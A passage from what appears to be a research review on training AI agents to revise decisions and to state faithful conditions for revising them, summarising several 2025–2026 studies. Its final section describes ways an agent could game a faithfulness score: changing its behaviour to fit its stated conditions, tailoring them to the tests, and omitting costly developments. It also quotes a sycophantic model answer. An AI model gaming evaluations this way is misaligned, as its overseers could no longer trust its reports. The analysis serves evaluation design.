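The prompts made no consistent difference. The named checklist raised agreement by 4.1 percentage points over no checklist on the scenarios in the table, but by only 1.9 points on the most complex ones, where the difference could be due to chance.

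### What the averages hide

Abouzahra also scored the models on individual rules. The table gives the lowest and highest counts in each group for the same 100 scenarios.

| Behaviour | Untrained | Original curriculum | Enriched curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly withdrew an action that still had other support | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 0–1 of 34 |
| Withdrew an action when its permission lapsed with the parent permission | 0–4 of 55 | 13 of 55 | 26–41 of 55 |
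| Kept an action whose permission did not depend on the parent | 6–15 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6–9 of 18 |
| Narrowed the last action in a forbidden combination | 5–14 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0–3 of 19 |
| Reported an illegitimate claim of authority | 1–63 of 67 | 0 of 67 | 0 of 67 |

The first row shows the surviving-support error. In the valve example, the model trained on the original curriculum would probably have withdrawn the insurance when A's certificate lapsed, although the laboratory report was enough to justify keeping it. The model's average agreement on such scenarios was still 0.84 because most of the other choices in them were easy.

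The count of false withdrawals also left out most of these errors. Abouzahra counted false withdrawals only at steps where the model had to withdraw something, and found 12 for this model. At least 14 of its 26 errors therefore came at steps where the right response was to withdraw nothing. Developers who measure precision this way could conclude that a model rarely withdraws sound actions even though it does so regularly.

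Training also made the 3B model worse at handling forbidden combinations, such as two purchases that the agent may make separately but not together. Neither curriculum contained such combinations. The untrained Qwen 7B correctly narrowed the second action in 14 of 19 cases, and the untrained 3B model did so in 5. After training on the enriched curriculum with the named checklist, the 3B model never narrowed the second action and proposed to carry it out in full in 18 cases.

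The missing reports are harder to explain. About a quarter of the training examples included an event to report, yet none of the four models reported any illegitimate events in the three test sets. Abouzahra suggests several possible causes, including a fault in how the software trained or ran the models, but did not test them. A purchasing agent with this defect might correctly ignore a forged approval but would not alert anyone to the forgery.

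### Why a model might learn the wrong rule

None of the scenarios in the original curriculum gave an action a second source of support, so whenever a fact behind an action failed, the right answer was to withdraw the action. A model could therefore get those examples right by withdrawing an action whenever an event overturned something the action listed, without learning to look for alternative support.

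The error occurred even though the prompt stated the correct rule and gave a worked example of an action that should continue because its other support still held. Two earlier models that Abouzahra trained on a smaller set of original scenarios made the same mistake in 15 and 16 of 34 cases. The results fit the shortcut, but as Abouzahra points out, one cannot tell from a model's choices what rule it uses internally.

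Testers can expose the shortcut with pairs of cases where the same event calls for opposite responses. For example, A's certificate lapses in both cases, but the factory has a laboratory report in only one.

| Rule the model follows | No report: should withdraw | Valid report: should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Never withdraw | Wrong | Right |
| Withdraw if the action lists the failed fact | Right | Wrong |
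| Withdraw if no sufficient support remains | Right | Right |

The first two rules each get half the cases right but never both cases in a pair, so testers should give credit only when both answers are correct. Otherwise, the untrained models would get credit for withdrawing none of the 34 actions whose support survived, even though they hardly ever withdrew anything.

Abouzahra recommends including such opposite cases in training. The results on delegated permissions suggest that this may not be enough. The enriched curriculum contained about equal numbers of permissions that do and do not lapse with their parent. Yet on the simpler delegation test, the model trained with the plain checklist made 75 percent of the necessary withdrawals and mishandled 67 percent of the actions it should have kept. It seems to have learned to withdraw more often after a revocation, with little ability to tell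 the two kinds of permission apart.

### How far the results go

Each of the four models was trained only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. This matters most for the small differences between prompts. A gap of 26 errors to at most one is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two curricula differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of adding alternative support.

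The untrained models stored most of their weights in about 4 bits instead of 8, and this lower precision can make a model less accurate. It probably doesn't explain a rise in recall from 0.03 to 0.86, but Abouzahra did not run the untrained 3B model at 8 bits to check. All the models were also older and small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might follow the written policy without special training.

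A more basic objection is that the task, as it stands, doesn't need a language model. The scenario labels every dependency and marks which messages are authentic, so ordinary code can compute the right answer, and Abouzahra used such code to produce the training examples. In a replay of the models' answers, a program with access to the same information blocked every unsafe proposal. Training would be more useful where the dependencies are described in prose and the agent has to judge whether a notice is genuine, but this study did not test that.

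### Learning to revise without revising too much

Other researchers have found that training a model to change its answers less, or more, can also affect its behavior in cases where it should do the opposite. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied models that give way when a user disagrees. If the model's first answer is right, the user in their test objects without giving a reason, and the model should keep its answer. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives evidence for the right one and should switch.

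After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to hold firm, using pairs of better and worse replies, the share of correct answers it abandoned under pressure on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing evidence also fell, by 53.7 points. When the model was trained on both behaviours together, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 26.4 points and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose by 0.9 points. Across four models and four datasets, joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations.

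Training examples that show a model what to leave unchanged can greatly improve its accuracy. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) trained a model that can replace words it has already written. When trained both to keep correct words and to fix wrong ones, the model had an accuracy of 44.05 percent and made an average of 1.27 changes per response. A version trained without examples of keeping correct words had an accuracy of 7.51 percent and made an average of 2.31 changes.

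*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar overcorrection. In its synthetic tests, a model quickly came to rely too heavily on the prompt when fine-tuned on premises that contradicted what it had learned. Mixing such examples into the model's original training worked much better, with accuracy approaching 100 percent whether or not the new premise mattered to the question.

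### Rewarding the right change of mind

Abouzahra showed the model the correct option for every action. Reinforcement learning instead has a model try a task repeatedly and makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. This can teach a model to abandon a failing plan only if the model already does so sometimes.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this with small models that played text puzzles. A key normally opens a chest, but even a working key fails 20 percent of the time. In some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock changes in a share *v* of games, then after *k* failures the probability that it has changed is

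π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k).

For v = 0.05, this probability is 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44 percent, so the player should try the key twice and then switch. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two. Afterwards they chose it 10 percent of the time after one failure and 77 percent after two, which is closer to the best strategy.

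The result reversed when switching was rare in the games the models first learned from. When the hammer appeared in no more than one in 232 of the relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to use it, and the models became even less likely to try it. Training compares attempts at the same puzzle in groups, and a model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt switches and wins. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously been too rare to learn.

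The untrained Llama model made none of the 754 necessary withdrawals in Abouzahra's tests, so teaching withdrawal through rewards alone could be difficult, because there may be too few successes to reward. The model gave only its most likely answer each time, and repeated sampling might produce a few successes, but developers would probably do better to start with worked examples, as Abouzahra did.

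Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in *ArgGYM* when they trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on formal arguments whose conclusions can lose their support. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent, but on one kind of problem only 1 of 2,480 training attempts earned a reward, and the model never learned to solve it. Success rose from 24.4 to 80.0 percent on tasks that required changing an argument to reach a given result, but only from 16.4 to 26.6 percent on tasks that required analysing one, such as working out which conclusions an update affects. On Belief-R, a separate test of revising conclusions in ordinary language, the model almost never revised when it should have, either before or after training.

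*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for remembering the latest value of a fact that had changed, such as the city where a user lives. The model had to rewrite a short set of notes after each conversation and answer from those notes alone. Training raised its average reward on invented conversations from 0.66 to 0.97. On real conversations, its correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78, so it still got most questions wrong. This improvement comes from a single training run.

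Trainers also have to decide what counts as the right answer when the evidence is incomplete. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a model that recommends flights and learns a user's preferences over five rounds. The first was trained on the flights that users actually preferred. The second was trained on the recommendations of a program that updated its beliefs optimally after each round but was still sometimes wrong. On new cases, the first model made the same choice as the program 69 percent of the time, and the second 84 percent. This measure favours the model trained to copy the program, but it is the relevant one for judging whether a model revises as far as the evidence warrants.

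A developer faces the same choice when turning past purchases into training examples. Labelling them by outcome would teach the agent to cancel orders that went wrong for reasons it could not have known in time, such as the breakdown of A's lorry on the 9th.

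## Training models to predict what would change their own behaviour

Abouzahra could work out the right answer to every training example from a written policy. Researchers who want to train a model to state what would change its own choice have no such policy, so they have to find the right answers by changing the model's input and running it again.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model to write reasoning that lets another language model, which they call the simulator, predict the first model's answers to changed questions.

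1. The researchers add a cue to a question with two possible answers, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one of them. The counterfactual is the same question without the cue.
2. The model answers both versions, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
3. The simulator reads the version with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, for comparison.
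4. The model rewrites any unfaithful reasoning, usually to admit that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The researchers then repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds.

A model can fail to admit that a cue influenced it, or blame a cue that made no difference. To penalise both errors, Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

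G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Recall is the share of influential cues that the simulator detects from the reasoning, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cues that it wrongly flags as influential. The G-mean is the geometric mean of recall and one minus the false positive rate, so it is zero for a model that never reports influence and for one that always does. On a set of logic questions, training raised the recall of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 12 to 87 percent, with a false positive rate below 3 percent. Assuming a false positive rate of 3 percent both before and after training, the G-mean rose from 0.34 to 0.92. The gains on four datasets ranged from 31 to 48 percentage points.

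Hase and Potts also tested the method on general questions, where the counterfactual was a related question written by a language model, for example with "most" changed to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points on four datasets and didn't rise on a fifth. On two of the four, the simulator improved just as much without seeing the reasoning, so the gain on those two came from changes in the model's answers.

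Planted cues are easier for a model to report on because it only has to consider one cue and say whether it mattered. On a general question, the model's reasoning has to show how it would handle something nobody has asked it yet, which is harder. Writing revision conditions is closer to this harder task.

Training a large Qwen model raised its G-mean from 34 to 72 percent when the cues favoured an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent when they counted against one (for example, a comment marking the answer as incorrect). This is discouraging for revision conditions, which mostly concern news that counts against the chosen option.

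### CHIVE: finding odd behaviour and testing its causes

Karvonen and colleagues look for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations, rather than planting cues, and work out what causes it. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses. It then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one at a time, and collects new responses after each. Another model counts how often the behaviour still occurs, and a judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

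Gemma 3's mistake about a function with parameters named "max" and "min" came from one of these investigations. The investigator renamed both parameters and also tried several other edits. An edit counts as mattering if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if the change is at most 15 points. The last column of the table applies these cut-offs.

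| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error | Does the edit matter? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | Yes |
| Rename only "min" | 7% | Yes |
| Rename only "max" | 17% | Yes |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | Yes |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Unclear, so left out |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Unclear, so left out |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | No |
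| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | No |

Most programmers would probably expect the comment to fix the mistake, but it hardly helped. Edits like this make good training examples because a model can't predict their effects just by naming whatever sounds relevant. They are also fairly cheap. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $26,000 for 28,330 investigations, or roughly 90 cents each.

### Yes-or-no predictions and open explanations

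Karvonen and colleagues used these results to train two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. After one of its own responses, each model saw a proposed edit and had to say whether the edit would change the behaviour. Each model trained on about 40,000 such questions. The larger model had also acted as its own investigator, so it could not have improved by copying a stronger model.

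The training carried over to a kind of test neither model had trained on. The researchers added hints to moral dilemmas and exam questions and asked each model whether its answer would change without them. The table shows the percentage of the time each model answered yes, before and after training.

| Model and type of question | The hint mattered | The hint did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B, moral dilemmas | 100 → 82 | 100 → 9 |
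| Qwen 8B, exam questions | 99 → 83 | 99 → 53 |
| Qwen 397B, moral dilemmas | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 397B, exam questions | 19 → 45 | 1 → 1 |

Before training, the small model predicted that nearly every hint would change its behaviour, much like an agent whose only revision condition is "anything changes". The large model predicted a change too rarely, and even after training it missed most of the hints that did change its behaviour.

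Both models also improved on new investigations, including some based on conversations from a different source. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to an edit that matters than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. After training, both models came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, a capable outside reader that had only read the conversation.

Open explanations are closer to revision conditions, because the model has to generate the changes itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to answer "why did you do that?" with a list of causes and an edit that would demonstrate each one. On the hint questions, the larger model's accuracy in listing the hint as a cause only when it mattered rose from 59 to 68 percent. The smaller model did not improve. After training, it listed the hint as a cause in 84 percent of the dilemmas where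 the hint mattered and 82 percent of those where it didn't.

The researchers then gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effect of new edits. Explanations produced after training helped weak models but misled strong ones, which had been predicting well from the conversation alone. The explanations described specific changes in confident terms but were often wrong. An agent's revision conditions could mislead a supervisor in the same way, since a precise but false condition is more persuasive than a vague one.

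There is some evidence that the trained models had learned more than this. When a behaviour had a single clear trigger, such as one phrase in the prompt, the models named it more often than before training. But Karvonen and colleagues treat this evidence as preliminary, because the same system produced both the training examples and the test.

### Tools that read a model's internals

If asking a model doesn't reveal what drives its choices, researchers might try to find out from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools for this. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into labelled features.

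None of the tools helped Opus predict which edits would change Gemma's behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro make these predictions either.

The tools often showed what Gemma was representing without showing what caused its behaviour. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Across 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three.

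### Whether models have privileged access to themselves

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have. To test for this, researchers train two models on the same data to predict the behaviour of one of them. If that model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model can, it probably has some privileged access.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about Qwen, then on the same number about Llama. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did, so they found no sign that a model has an advantage in predicting itself.

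*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had found the opposite with the same two models. Each model learned to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen's answer to an exam question, and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time and Llama 58.1 percent. Without training, Qwen got both right 8.9 percent of the time.

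The difference may come from the tasks. To predict what it would answer without a hint, Qwen can answer the question again, while Llama has to guess what Qwen would say. It is harder for a model to simulate how often it would make an odd mistake in a long conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that on such a varied task, both models may still be learning how the target generally behaves, and that privileged access might show up only with more training data.

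Other results are mixed too. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations had a small advantage, even over explanations from stronger models. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

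If Karvonen and colleagues are right, a developer could train a separate model on an agent's past decisions and have it write or check the revision conditions.

### Introspective coupling

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, which makes the training labels out of date. Suppose the agent switched to supplier B at $90 when the labels were made, but training has since moved its threshold to $80. If it learned the labels perfectly, it would still report $90.

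Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They trained Qwen3-8B on fixed explanations of its original behaviour and added a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour:

loss = explanation error + λ × behavioural drift

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The model's behaviour still drifted a little, but its explanations drifted with it. On exam questions with hints, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour about 88 percent of the time and its original behaviour 78.5 percent of the time. When the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one 79 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues call this pattern introspective coupling, and it disappeared when they removed the penalty.

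To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the changed model. The copy was right 78.5 percent of the time, less often than the changed model was when explaining itself.

The explanations also covered behaviour the model learned during the same training. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without showing it explanations of those answers. In 90.5 percent of cases, it correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answer.

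Coupling seems to require labels that mostly agree with the model's current behaviour. When Guo and colleagues controlled the level of agreement, coupling appeared at 70 percent but not at 60 percent. However, it also appeared when all the labels came from Llama, even though these matched Qwen's original labels only 53 percent of the time. The researchers say their account of when coupling occurs is incomplete.

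If coupling holds for agents, a developer could keep updating a model without collecting new explanation labels each time. But this would not help with conditions the agent has already recorded.

### Work that comes closest to training revision conditions

No published study appears to train agents directly to write revision conditions. The closest is *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), which rewards a model for mentioning a factor only when that factor changed its answer.

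In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". The model's explanation should mention the secrecy if its answer changes to Jordan wanting to take the credit, but not if the answer stays the same. The model gets one point for following this rule and zero otherwise.

Cheah and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters and measured the correlation between inserted text's effect on the models' answers and its mention in their explanations. Training raised the correlation from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, depending on the model and whether the inserted text was a random word or someone's opinion. Ordinary fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels taught the models to detect an influential word, but they still left it out of their explanations. An agent might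 likewise learn to answer "would a strike change your order?" correctly and still not list a strike among the conditions for revisiting the order.

In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent predicts what an action will achieve and lists ways the prediction could fail before it gathers new evidence. These checks apply to an action the agent is about to take, so they do not cover later changes.

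*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) borrows an idea from a book by Annie Duke, the proponent of kill criteria. Before reading a user's reply, the agent records its main claims, its evidence for each and its confidence. In one set of code reviews, five Gemini models gave up correct work after a mistaken complaint in 9 to 28 percent of cases without this record and in less than 1 percent with it. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little. This supports having agents write their conditions for revisiting a decision before new information arrives, though Bui's method involves no training.

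*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain the scores that another model gives to responses. A proposed explanation passes the strictest test only if adding the named feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. A developer could test an agent's stated condition, such as "B's price falls below $90", in the same way, by checking that the agent switches to B at $89 and stays with A at $91.

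### An illustrative scoring rule

A developer training an agent on revision conditions would need to score a whole set of them at once. The following rule illustrates one way to do this and does not come from any of these studies.

Suppose the agent orders from A and records its conditions for revisiting that choice. The developer has a list of 20 possible developments that the agent has not seen, and 6 of them should change the decision. A separate reader decides which developments meet a recorded condition. The agent gets one point for each of the 6 that meets a condition, and loses half a point for each false alarm.

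| Recorded conditions | Hits | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Reconsider if anything changes" | 6 | 14 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| One extreme condition: "B's price falls below $40" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Several specific conditions | 5 | 1 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

Under this rule, the agent should add a condition if the developments it would newly catch have more than a one-in-three chance of mattering. If that chance is *p*, each one adds *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3.

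The size of the penalty should reflect what a false alarm costs. If a review of the order costs $300 and switching suppliers saves $1,000, a hit gains $700 and a false alarm loses $300. The penalty should then be 300/700, or about 0.43 points, so half a point is reasonable here but would be too high if switching saved $10,000.

The score also depends on the mix of developments. With 6 that matter and only 10 that do not, "anything changes" would score 6 − 5 = 1, as much as the extreme condition. Cheah and colleagues used equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions so that always mentioning the insertion would earn no more than chance. But under this rule, an equal split of 10 and 10 would give "anything changes" 10 − 5 = 5 points. Developers could avoid rewarding that answer by including many developments that do not matter, which would also be more realistic.

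To reward correct conditions, the developer would use the factory's costs to identify the 6 developments. If the aim were to reward faithful conditions, the developer would identify them from fresh runs of the agent, as in Lumbroso's reconstruction test.

### How an agent could game the score

An agent could raise its faithfulness score by changing its behaviour to fit its conditions. If it writes "B's price falls below $40" and learns to stay with A until that happens, the condition becomes faithful but is still incorrect.

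The training studies can't rule out this kind of shift. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered before training and did not update the labels afterwards. They acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the models' decisions moving towards those labels. Some of the improvement that Hase and Potts found on general questions came from changed answers. A penalty for drift is one safeguard. Karvonen and colleagues tried one on Qwen3-8B and kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve.

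If the agent correctly writes $90 but doesn't switch until $70, the developer should want its behaviour to move towards the stated condition. Li and colleagues suggest training models in this direction when the explanation describes what the model ought to do. A score for faithfulness alone would not distinguish this improvement from the move to $40.

An agent could also learn which changes the testers tend to make. If every training example involves a lapsed certificate, a late delivery or a price cut, the agent can list those three for every order and never consider the port. The training studies give good reason to expect this. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between planted cues and general questions, and Cheah and colleagues found that training on random words carried over only weakly to people's opinions in one model and not at all in the other. To detect this, developers could hold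 out whole categories of developments for testing, such as strikes or changes in the factory's own plans. They would also need to test developments close to the threshold, because a test in which B's price only falls to $35 can't distinguish a $90 condition from a $40 one.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two cruder tricks. Their models did not copy more of the prompt to be sure of mentioning the right word, but their explanations got shorter, especially when the models judged that the inserted word had no influence. Similar caution could lead an agent to omit unlikely but costly developments from its record, since the scoring rule gives one point for catching either a small price cut or a cancelled machine. Developers could instead weight each development by the money at stake.

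The agent may also describe a bad decision rule accurately. Hase and Potts say they are "agnostic" about what a model should treat as good evidence. In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and says they think it wasn't. After training, the model reasons that it was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no. The model is now honest about why it answers no, but it still gives in to the user.

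An agent that always orders from the first supplier on the list could write "I would switch if B were listed first" and earn the full reward for faithfulness. This would be useful for a supervisor to know, but the agent would still be choosing suppliers by their place on the list. Rewarding faithfulness could even favour such rules, since they are easier to state completely than a careful comparison of costs. The developer therefore has to reward good purchases as well, and check that the agent's choices do not get worse as its stated conditions become more faithful.
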